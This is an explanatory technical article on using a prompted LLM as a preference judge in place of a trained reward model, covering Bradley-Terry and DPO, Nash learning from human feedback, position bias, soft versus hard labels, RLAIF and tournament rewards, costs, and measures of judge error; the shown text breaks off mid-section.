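# Using an LLM as a preference judge in place of a trained reward model: how the judge's errors affect the trained policy

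## Preference functions, reward models and the goal of preference training

Preference training is a late stage in building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model has already learned to predict text from a vast body of writing and, usually, to imitate good example answers. Developers then train it to favour the answers people prefer. They use comparisons of two answers to the same prompt, because these are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

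In the standard method, human labellers compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score individual answers in a way that reproduces the labellers' choices. Developers can instead drop the reward model, prompt another language model to act as a judge, and train directly on its verdicts. Any judge will sometimes pick an answer that people would not have picked, and training can pass those mistakes on to the finished model. How much damage they do depends on the goal of the training.

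### One prompt, two responses

A model could answer the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" with three plain sentences explaining that air scatters blue light more than red, or with a page that includes the physics. If we asked a hundred people which response they prefer, perhaps seventy would choose the short one.

Here x is the prompt, y is the short response and y' is the long one. The true preference function P*(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that a person drawn at random from the target population prefers y to y', here about 0.7. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, base their account of preference training on this function and assume that it is antisymmetric, meaning P*(y ≻ y' | x) + P*(y' ≻ y | x) = 1. So if 70% prefer the short response, 30% prefer the long one, and a response compared with itself has a preference probability of one half. A value of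 0.7 may mean that 70% of people firmly prefer y and 30% firmly prefer y', or that everybody wavers between the two.

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to a prompt. It generates text piece by piece, with a probability for each next piece, and multiplying these gives a probability π(y | x) for every complete response. Seen this way the model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses. Comparing two policies means drawing a response from each and averaging the preference:

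P*(π ≻ π' | x) = E[P*(y ≻ y' | x)], with y drawn from π and y' from π'.

This average is the win rate of π against π'. If π gives the short answer 80% of the time and π' gives it 20% of the time, the win rate of π is 0.62. When there are many prompts, the win rate is also averaged over them.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the win rate is the only measure of a model's quality that comparison data support. They require such a measure to meet two conditions. When the model and its opponent each have only one possible response, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. When prompts or responses vary, the measure must weight each case by how often that case occurs. They prove that only a win rate against some chosen opponent meets both conditions, though the individual probabilities may be rescaled by an increasing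 function. The proof leaves the opponent open, and much of what follows depends on that choice.

### The reward-model route

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids choosing an opponent by giving each response a score of its own. Developers start from a model that has already learned from example answers. This is the reference policy, π_ref. They sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to mark the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model r(x, y) to the results. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model:

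P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A response that leads by one point is preferred with probability 0.73, and one that leads by three points with probability 0.95. Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

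With the reward model in hand, developers adjust the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely produces. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that drifts away from them maximises unreliable scores. Second, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

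The problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π_r. The solution also shows how much work β does. With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds over its rival by about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000, and a one-point mistake in the reward has exactly the same effect as a one-point merit.

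Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges this formula to express the reward as β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Where one score per response fails

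DPO drops the reward model but keeps the strong Bradley-Terry assumption. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry fixes the probability that they prefer A to C at about 0.778.

A population's preferences can violate the assumption more severely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example with three responses. A third of the population ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃, another third ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the rest rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two thirds of the population prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, this is called a Condorcet cycle. A reward model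 would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. Given equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit assigns all three responses the same score, so it predicts a probability of one half for every pair. Each prediction is off by one sixth, however many people the developers ask.

Liu and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce every majority verdict if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle. It is harder to say how often cycles occur. If at least three labellers each rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. But random ranking is a much more realistic assumption for questions of taste than for questions with a right answer, where most people would rank a wrong answer last. For three responses, Liu and colleagues sampled uniformly from the possible mixtures of rankings and found cycles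 in about 6% of them.

Practitioners often know about the problem and accept it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data for reward models, treats Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly cyclic. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each response corresponds to a vector of numbers, the log-odds of any antisymmetric preference function split into a difference of scores and a purely cyclic remainder. Bradley-Terry keeps only the difference of scores. Adding the cyclic part to a reward model built on Gemma-2B, a small open model, improved its result on the test set RewardBench 2 by 1.23%. This modest gain suggests that scores capture most of what such test sets measure.

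Scores can also go wrong when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people naming a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two. But a Bradley-Terry reward, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, ranks responses by their total number of pairwise wins, and red has seven wins to blue's six. A policy that maximises this reward therefore answers "red", although most of the five prefer blue. Removing green from the list changes the policy's answer to blue, even though nobody's preference between red and blue has changed.

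### Preference training as a game

Munos and colleagues drop the scores and work with preferences between pairs. They also stop fixing the opponent in advance. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π' of P*(π ≻ π').

One can read this as a game in which two players each choose a policy and the payoff is the win rate. Since P* is antisymmetric, neither player has an advantage, so a solution wins at least half the time against every other policy. Such a solution is called a Nash policy, after the Nash equilibrium of game theory.

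With the five colour-choosers, the Nash policy always answers "blue". In the three-response cycle, each response loses to another by two to one, so the Nash policy gives each a third of the time, and any opponent wins exactly half the time. Liu and colleagues show that in general, barring exact ties, the Nash policy always gives the same response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each alternative, and otherwise mixes at least three responses.

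Training rarely reaches the Nash policy exactly, so one needs a measure of how far short it falls. The standard choice is the duality gap:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P*(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P*(π ≻ π₂).

This is the best win rate any opponent achieves against π, minus the worst win rate of π against any opponent. The two terms add up to one by antisymmetry, so the gap equals twice the best opponent's win rate minus one. The best opponent's win rate is at least one half, since an opponent can copy π, and at most one, so the gap is between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when π is a Nash policy. In the three-response cycle, a policy that always answers y₁ has a gap of one third, since y₃ beats it two thirds of the time. The policy that always answers "red" has a gap of one fifth.

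The gap is a better measure of a policy than its distance from the Nash policy. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. The Nash policy always gives the first response. A policy that always gives the second is as far from the Nash policy as possible, but its gap is only 0.02 because people are almost evenly split.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) offers the strongest argument for the Nash policy as a goal when users disagree. It assumes that each user has a private level of satisfaction with each response and chooses between pairs with some randomness, picking the more satisfying response more reliably when the difference is larger. It then takes the ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could reach to the average each training method delivers in the worst case. For Nash learning, this ratio grows in proportion to how sharply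 users' choices follow their satisfaction, and no method can guarantee a better ratio from one comparison per user. For RLHF and DPO, which must also stay near the reference policy, the ratio can grow exponentially. These results assume unlimited comparisons from real users and concern the worst possible population. They support the Nash policy as a target but do not show how close practical training gets to it.

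Zhang and Ranganath are less convinced that this game should be favoured over others. Rescaling the preference probabilities gives other games with different solutions, and they see no reason to treat satisfying people as a zero-sum game. They also found that methods which optimise win rates do worse in practice than they should in theory, because the optimisation is difficult.

In practice the game usually includes a KL penalty too, for much the same reasons as before. Each player pays for straying from the reference policy, now with weight τ:

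J(π, π') = P*(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one Nash policy. It satisfies an equation that looks familiar from the reward-model route:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P*(y ≻ π* | x)/τ).

The response's win rate against the Nash policy takes the place of the reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, measure progress in this game with the same duality gap, but with J instead of the plain win rate. With the KL penalty, an opponent that moves far from π_ref may beat the Nash policy more than half the time, because the penalty lowers the opponent's payoff but doesn't prevent it from winning. The gap can also exceed 1, because the KL terms are not capped at 1.

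### A judge in place of the population

All of this assumes that P* is known, but nobody knows it. Estimating a single value of P* to within five percentage points takes answers from roughly four hundred people, and a policy in training keeps producing new pairs of responses. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that most analyses treat the preference game as fixed and known, whereas in real training the payoffs can be learned only through costly queries.

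So developers query a substitute for P*. Munos and colleagues suggested starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then refining it with human data. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, study how to find a policy with a small duality gap under P* when one can consult only an imperfect P̂. A prompted judge is one such P̂, and its verdicts can be inconsistent. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three models from 2024 and 2025 judge long answers to questions and found cyclic verdicts at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random error may not explain these cycles, since Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies in language models' choices that no single ranking plus noise can reproduce.

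Training on P̂ moves the policy towards the Nash policy of P̂, so the judge's errors relative to P* carry over to the policy. In the earlier three-response cycle, a judge might have the correct probabilities for two of the three pairs but put the probability that y₃ is preferred to y₁ at 0.4 instead of two thirds. Under P̂, y₁ then beats both alternatives, so the cycle disappears and the Nash policy always answers y₁. This policy has a duality gap of zero under P̂ but one third under P*, because two in three people prefer y₃ to y₁.

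## How an LLM judge supplies the training signal

A judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt, so P̂ depends on the prompt and on how developers read the judge's answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) set out a labelling procedure that later studies borrowed. The paper first circulated in 2023 and its models are now old, but developers still follow the same basic steps.

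### From two responses to a win probability

Suppose the judge must compare two summaries of a Reddit post. The prompt starts with instructions. A short version tells the model it is an expert rater and asks which summary is better. A detailed version first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the guidelines that human labellers receive. Developers can add a few worked examples. The prompt then gives the post, the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and an unfinished line, "Preferred Summary=", for the model to complete.

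The next token, or piece of text, should now be "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues took the model's probabilities for these two tokens and rescaled them to add up to one. In the blue-sky example, suppose the short response y is number 1 and the long response y' is number 2. If the judge puts 0.60 on "1", 0.15 on "2" and the rest on other tokens, rescaling gives the short response 0.80 and the long one 0.20.

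The judge then sees the same pair in the opposite order. Suppose that it now gives 0.45 to the long response, in first place, and 0.55 to the short one. The short response still leads, but by much less, because this judge leans towards whatever comes first. Write q(a, b) for the probability that the judge picks a when a comes first and b second. Here q(y, y') = 0.80 and q(y', y) = 0.45. A preference function would make these two numbers add up to one, but they add up to 1.25. Averaging the two orders repairs this:

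P̂(y ≻ y' | x) = ½ [q(y, y') + 1 − q(y', y)].

The short response gets ½ (0.80 + 0.55) = 0.675 and the long one gets ½ (0.45 + 0.20) = 0.325. The two values always add up to one because swapping y and y' in the formula reverses the sign of both q terms. A response compared with itself gets one half. The averaged P̂ is therefore antisymmetric, as the preference game requires.

Antisymmetry doesn't make P̂ accurate. A judge that always picks the first response gives P̂ = ½ for every pair, which is antisymmetric but doesn't show which response is better. A weaker position bias pulls P̂ part of the way towards ½. Suppose a judge without position bias would give the short response a probability of 0.70, and the bias adds one to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The short response then gets 0.86 in first place and 0.46 in second, for an average of 0.66. Small models have the strongest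 position bias. The smallest labeller that Lee and colleagues tested chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest.

Many judges write out their reasoning before they answer. Lee and colleagues generated a rationale, added it to the prompt, and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2". With the short instructions, this raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. With the detailed instructions, agreement reached 78.0%. But the resulting probabilities depend on that one rationale, and a different one might have led to a different verdict. Averaging over several rationales reduces this dependence, but when Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 randomly sampled ones, agreement fell, to 72.8% at the most random setting, perhaps because random sampling produces worse rationales.

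Some judges return more than a choice between two numbers. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) lists ties, "unclear" and graded preferences among the possible verdicts. The default judge in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source package for running LLM judges, reads both answers, gives each a score from 0 to 10, and converts the difference into a probability:

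P̂(A ≻ B) = σ(0.3 · (s_A − s_B)).

A two-point lead gives 0.65, and the largest possible lead, ten points, gives only 0.95, so this judge's preferences are never near-certain. It is still a pairwise judge, because an answer's score may change when it is paired with a different answer.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the update

Developers can train on the probability 0.675 itself, a soft label, or round it to "the short response wins", a hard label. To see the difference, let h be the short response's lead in reward, or in the reward that DPO derives from the policy. The usual loss for a label p is

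−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h),

and a training step pushes h in proportion to p − σ(h). When DPO starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so h = 0 and σ(h) = ½. The soft label pushes with a strength of 0.175 and the hard label with 0.5. As h grows, the soft label's push fades, and it stops at h ≈ 0.73, where σ(h) = 0.675. The hard label never stops pushing on this pair.

Rounding therefore adds its own error. In the example P* is 0.7, so the soft label is off by 0.025 and the hard label by 0.3. Even a perfect judge's label would be off by 0.3 after rounding. Developers can avoid the rounding error by drawing the hard label at random, with the short response winning 67.5% of the time. The hard labels then average to the soft label, though they are noisier than the soft label itself.

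### Where the verdicts enter training

The oldest use of a judge is to label data for a reward model. Lee and colleagues had the judge label a fixed set of response pairs, fitted a reward model to the soft labels, and then trained the policy on the reward model's scores. The judge is not used during reinforcement learning. The reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot reproduce cycles in the judge's preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

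DPO needs no reward model, so the labels can go straight into the policy's loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the offline version, in which each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, all collected in advance. Because the examples stay fixed while the policy changes during training, more and more of the labels apply to responses the policy would no longer give.

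In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the judge to label new responses throughout training. At each step, they sampled two responses from the current policy, had the judge compare them in both orders, averaged the scores, and applied the DPO loss to the winner and loser. The policy influences which pairs the judge compares, but the update treats each pair and its label as fixed data.

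Human raters compared the result with ordinary offline DPO. On Reddit summaries, they preferred online DPO in 63.7% of cases and offline DPO in 7.7%, with ties in the rest. The figures were 58.6% and 20.2% for helpful dialogue, and 60.3% and 3.8% for harmless dialogue. Online labels also improved results with two other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. Online and offline training differed in both the responses and the source of the labels, since people labeled the old responses and an LLM judge labeled the fresh ones. Still, the results show that a judge's labels on fresh responses can train a better policy than human labels on old ones.

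A judge can also supply rewards for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set each response's reward to the share of the other responses that it beats. If four responses have three, two, one and no wins, their rewards are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, which GRPO converts to about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

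Dividing by the standard deviation matters when the judge is unsure. Suppose four responses are almost equally good, and the judge's soft probabilities give them average win rates of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, nearly as large as before. A judge error of two percentage points can then decide which response the policy learns to favour.

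The other responses in the group come from the current policy π, so a response's win rate within the group estimates P̂(y ≻ π | x). This is also the payoff in the Nash-style game when the policy plays against itself. But rewarding whatever beats the current policy need not lead to the Nash policy. In the three-response cycle from the previous section, a policy that mostly answers y₁ moves towards y₃, which beats y₁. It then moves towards y₂, which beats y₃, and eventually back to y₁. Methods for the Nash game add terms such as the KL penalty to make the policy converge. They also need sensible probabilities as payoffs. Rounding them does not change the solution of the plain game if one response beats every other, because the Nash policy gives that response either way. In a cycle, or with a KL penalty, rounding can change the solution.

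### What RLAIF found

Training on a language model's preferences is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 with a mixture of human and AI labels, which left open whether AI labels could replace human ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by fitting one reward model to human labels and another to an LLM judge's labels, training a policy with each, and asking people to rank the outputs. The judge was the largest model in PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, and the policy was the smallest.

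People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting policy on 71% of summaries and 63% of helpful dialogues. For the policy trained on human labels, the rates were 73% and 64%. When the two trained policies were compared directly, people preferred each about equally often. On the harmlessness task, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-label policy's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the starting policy. Part of the gain on summaries came from length, since both trained policies wrote longer ones. A statistical correction for length reduced the summary preference rates from 71% to 59% for the AI-label policy and from 73% to 61% for the human-label policy.

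The judge didn't have to be larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. It agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the largest model. Yet people preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 68% of the time. After the length correction, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large judge. Soft labels and order averaging may explain part of this. When a small judge picks the same position in both orders, the averaged preference is near one half, so the pair has little influence on the reward model.

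In a second experiment, two versions of the large judge's prompt gave agreement rates of 76.1% and 78.0%. People preferred the policy trained with the higher-agreement prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. But the reward model trained with that prompt was less accurate at predicting human choices, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the other. With only two policies, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy it produces.

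Later work has questioned both the need for the reward model and the source of the gains. When Guo and colleagues showed people summaries from four methods side by side, people chose online DPO 58% of the time, and none of RLAIF, RLHF and offline DPO got more than 7%. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* argues that many reported gains from AI feedback arise because developers had the policy imitate answers from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then trained it on verdicts from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. Imitating GPT-4's answers alone gave better results than the full pipeline. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which the judge is much stronger than the model that wrote the example answers. Such a difference in strength can't explain the experiment with the small labeller, which was no larger than the policy.

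### Scoring one response at a time

A judge can also grade a response without comparing it to another. In direct-RLAIF, Lee and colleagues' version of this, the prompt asks the judge for a score from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities and rescaled to a range of −1 to 1. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to "6", 0.5 to "7" and 0.3 to "8", the average is 7.1 and the reward is about 0.36. This method needs no reward model, but it shares a reward model's limitation of giving each response a single score.

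Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the scorer and compared this policy with one trained using a reward model fitted to the same labeller's verdicts. People preferred the policy trained directly on the scores 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. For helpful dialogue, the scorer was the same model as the starting policy, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

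Researchers disagree about whether LLM judges are more accurate when they score or when they compare. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two language models assess written descriptions from a reinforcement learning task and checked the results against the rewards that followed. Both models were more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The stronger model mostly gave scores at the extremes, 0 or 9, so half of the comparisons derived from its scores were ties.

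He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Direct Advantage Regression*, using ten judges and human labels for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. On every task with usable results, every judge agreed with people more often when it scored responses separately than when it compared them. GPT-4's agreement was 76.1% with scores and 72.9% with comparisons on summaries, and 79.1% and 55.6% on harmlessness. For comparisons, the study measured agreement separately for each order of the two responses and averaged the two rates, instead of averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner. A judge that always picks the first response therefore gets 50% agreement, even if its averaged probabilities would clearly favour the better response. Scoring responses separately avoids this problem, so part of the gap may come from how the study handled order.

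The training results also don't show whether scores or pairwise labels work better. With scores as the reward, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained policy's summaries to the reference summaries between 66% and 98% of the time, depending on the training algorithm. With pairwise labels, online DPO reached 78%.

Direct scores cause a problem in GRPO when they tie. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a judge gives every response in a group the same score, the score contributes nothing to their ranking. Such ties become more likely as training proceeds, because more responses score an 8 or a 9. Asking the judge to compare responses instead forces it to distinguish between them.

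### Tournaments in place of scores

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared absolute scores, pairwise win rates and tournaments in the same training set-up. The policy, an open model called Qwen2.5-7B, searched the web and wrote eight long research reports for each prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-72B judged the reports against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for that prompt.

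For the pairwise reward, the judge compared all 28 pairs of the eight reports, and each report's reward was its win rate. In the simplest tournament, the judge compared the reports in random pairs and the winners advanced until one remained, with each win earning a point. This took seven comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran between one and eight tournaments per prompt, added up each report's points, and rescaled the totals so that the highest became 1 and the lowest 0. They also tried tournaments in which the judge picked two winners from each group of four. All the methods included a separate reward for correct formatting.

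After the first pass through the training data, the five absolute-score methods averaged 39.0 on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. The pairwise reward scored 46.3, and three tournaments per prompt scored 52.3. After the second pass, the best tournament setting scored 55.1 and the pairwise reward 50.6. One absolute-score method, GDPO, caught up with the pairwise reward, scoring 50.7. GDPO normalises each criterion's score separately before combining them, so the results depend on how the training algorithm processes scores as well as how the judge produces them.

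These figures come from single training runs and are noisy. Moving from three tournaments per prompt to four lowered the first-pass score from 52.3 to 46.3, although four should give a more reliable ranking. Yang and colleagues tried ten settings, so some of the best setting's lead is probably luck.

The test also used the same judge model as the training, so Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, grade the policies from the first pass. All the simple tournament settings still scored higher (38.6 to 43.1) than pairwise rewards (35.5) and the best absolute-score method (33.5). But their order changed. The setting with three tournaments per prompt, the clear winner under the training judge, fell behind those with two and four, so at least part of its advantage was specific to that judge. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, the differences were small, with pairwise rewards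 scoring 51.7 and tournaments between 51.1 and 52.5.

A tournament can beat a comparison of every pair, even though comparing every pair gives the judge more chances to tell the reports apart. One reason could be that a tournament concentrates the reward on the single best report. Suppose the judge ranks eight reports perfectly consistently. With all pairs compared, the rewards fall in equal steps, and the second-best report gets 0.86. In a knockout with random pairings, the best report always earns three points, but the second-best earns only 1.43 on average because it sometimes meets the best one early. After rescaling, the second-best gets about 0.48 and the third-best about 0.33. A tournament therefore does more than estimate the win rate against the current policy with fewer comparisons, and the link between that win rate and the Nash game doesn't carry over to it.

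The order in which the judge sees the reports may also affect its choices. In the 28 comparisons, it sees each pair in only one order, so any bias towards one position remains in the win rates. The tournament reshuffles the reports before every round, so the reports that benefit from this bias can at least change between rounds.

### Judge or reward model

LLM judges are much cheaper than human labellers. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair in both orders with GPT-4 cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human label. Lushtaku and colleagues report that current models cost between $0.25 and $4.16 per thousand judgements. Even the most expensive of these can label a pair in both orders for about a seventh of the 2023 GPT-4 price.

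A judge inside the training loop has to make far more judgements, though. Labelling the 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset in both orders takes 184,000 judgements, after which the reward model scores the policy's outputs. Guo and colleagues updated the policy on batches of 128 prompts, so judging each pair in both orders over a run of 12,000 steps takes about three million judgements. At the prices Lushtaku and colleagues report, this would cost roughly $800 to $13,000. Human labels for the same pairs would cost about a million dollars.

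In GRPO the number of judgements also depends on how the judge works through the group:

| Method | Judgements for K responses | With K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response once | K | 8 |
| Compare each response with the next, in a circle | K | 8 |
| One knockout tournament | K − 1 | 7 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 3(K − 1) | 21 |
| Compare every pair in one order | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | K(K − 1) | 56 |

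Liu, Yu and colleagues found that comparing every pair made training about six times slower than scoring. Even with scoring, running a judge that reasons before answering took as many machines as training the policy. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, one tournament per prompt took 60 hours of training instead of 11, even though it needed fewer judgements than scoring each report once. The judge has to read two long reports for each comparison, and each round can't start until the previous one finishes, which may account for some of the difference.

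Developers have found several ways to cut the cost. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes the circular scheme in the table. *IRPM* (2026) describes a scheme that compares every response with a single reference response from the group. Both save money by comparing each response with fewer others, so one wrong verdict has more influence on that response's reward.

Developers can change a judge's criteria by editing its prompt. When Guo and colleagues edited the prompt to ask for shorter responses, the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and their quality remained above that of the starting policy. To make the same change with a reward model, developers would have to collect new labels and refit the model. In both cases they have to retrain the policy.

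A trained reward model and a prompted judge also differ in how they handle new kinds of response. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the policy's new responses looked quite unlike the pairs the reward model was trained on, and the reward model was poor at telling good ones from bad. It was built on a language model of only half a billion parameters, and larger reward models should do better. A prompted judge isn't trained on a set of pairs that the policy's responses can come to differ from, which is one reason Lee and colleagues gave for the success of direct-RLAIF. The judge can still misjudge unfamiliar responses, and training may steer the policy towards the ones it gets wrong.

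Much of this difference comes from the form of the reward model. *GRAM* (2025) compared reward models that output only a score with ones that, like a judge, generate a verdict as text. The models that generated text did better on unfamiliar data, although both kinds had learned from preference labels. *GRAM* also concludes that a good prompt alone isn't enough, even with a strong language model.

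Developers can therefore train a model to judge and then use it exactly like a prompted one. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle personal information appropriately, uses both kinds of judge. The prompted judge is a language model with human annotations in its prompt. The trained judge learned from the annotators' preferences, rated from −2 to +2, and from their labels for privacy leaks. Both compare every pair of responses in a group. Training can also remedy identical scores. *Correct Is Not Enough* trained its reward model on sets of good and deliberately damaged solutions to the same problem, so that the model could tell apart the similar responses that GRPO has to rank.

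## Measuring the distance between a judge and true preferences

Suppose 60% of people prefer response y to y', and a judge assigns a probability of 1 to y being preferred. The judge has picked the majority's favourite, so its error is zero under some measures, but its probability is off by 0.4, which is a large error under others.

### Four measures

The strictest measure is the uniform error, the largest gap between the judge and the population on any prompt and any pair of responses:

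ε = sup over x, y, y' of |P̂(y ≻ y' | x) − P*(y ≻ y' | x)|.

The supremum, "sup", is the maximum when there are finitely many pairs. Guarantees about the final policy use ε because it covers every possible response, so a bound on it holds however training changes the policy. But a single badly judged pair can make ε large, even if no model would produce that pair.

The average error describes typical pairs instead. It needs a stated distribution, usually two responses drawn from the reference policy:

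average error = √E[(P̂(y ≻ y' | x) − P*(y ≻ y' | x))²].

The average error, measured as a root mean square, never exceeds the uniform error, and it limits how common large errors can be. The share of pairs with an error of at least t is no more than (average error/t)². With an average error of 0.05, the judge can be off by 0.5 or more on at most 1% of pairs. The average doesn't identify those pairs, and training may make them more common.

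Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge favours the response that most people prefer. It doesn't measure how far the judge's probabilities are from P*. A judge that always picks the majority's choice but reports only 0 or 1 has perfect agreement, yet its uniform error is close to 0.5 if some pairs divide people almost evenly. A judge that reports 0.5 for every pair, which provides no information, has a uniform error of at most 0.5.

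Many studies have only one person's label for each pair, which lowers the score a judge can reach. If 70% of people prefer y, a judge that picks y will match a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites published findings that people agree with one another 81% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% of the time on Chatbot Arena, two collections of chatbot comparisons. A judge that matches 75% of single labels could be close to the highest possible score on one dataset and well below it on another.

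Calibration compares the judge's probabilities with how often people make the same choice. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, define it separately from accuracy. For a choice between two responses, their condition is

P(a person prefers y | P̂ = p) ≈ p for every p.

If a judge is calibrated, then among all the pairs where it reports 0.7 for a response, people choose that response about 70% of the time. Because this is an average over different pairs, errors can cancel. Suppose the judge reports 0.7 for its favoured response whether that response is long or short, while the true probability is 0.5 for the long ones and 0.9 for the short ones. If both kinds are equally common, the judge is calibrated at 0.7, even though it overrates every long response by 0.2 and underrates every short one by 0.2.

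The four measures can rank judges quite differently. Take four equally common kinds of pair, in which people choose the more popular response with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.52:

| Judge's probabilities for the more popular response | Uniform error | Average error | Agreement | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 100% | No |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 50%, by coin toss | Yes |
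| 0.68, 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 75% | Nearly |

The judge in the last row is by far the closest to P*, but it has lower agreement than two much worse judges because it picks the wrong side of one near-tie. The third judge has perfect agreement and perfect calibration but is still off by 0.22 on the clearest pairs.

### Random and systematic error

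A judge may give different verdicts when it sees the same pair twice. Suppose people prefer y with probability 0.6 and the judge picks y in 80% of queries. If developers average m independent verdicts, the expected squared error is

(P̂ − P*)² + P̂(1 − P̂)/m = 0.04 + 0.16/m.

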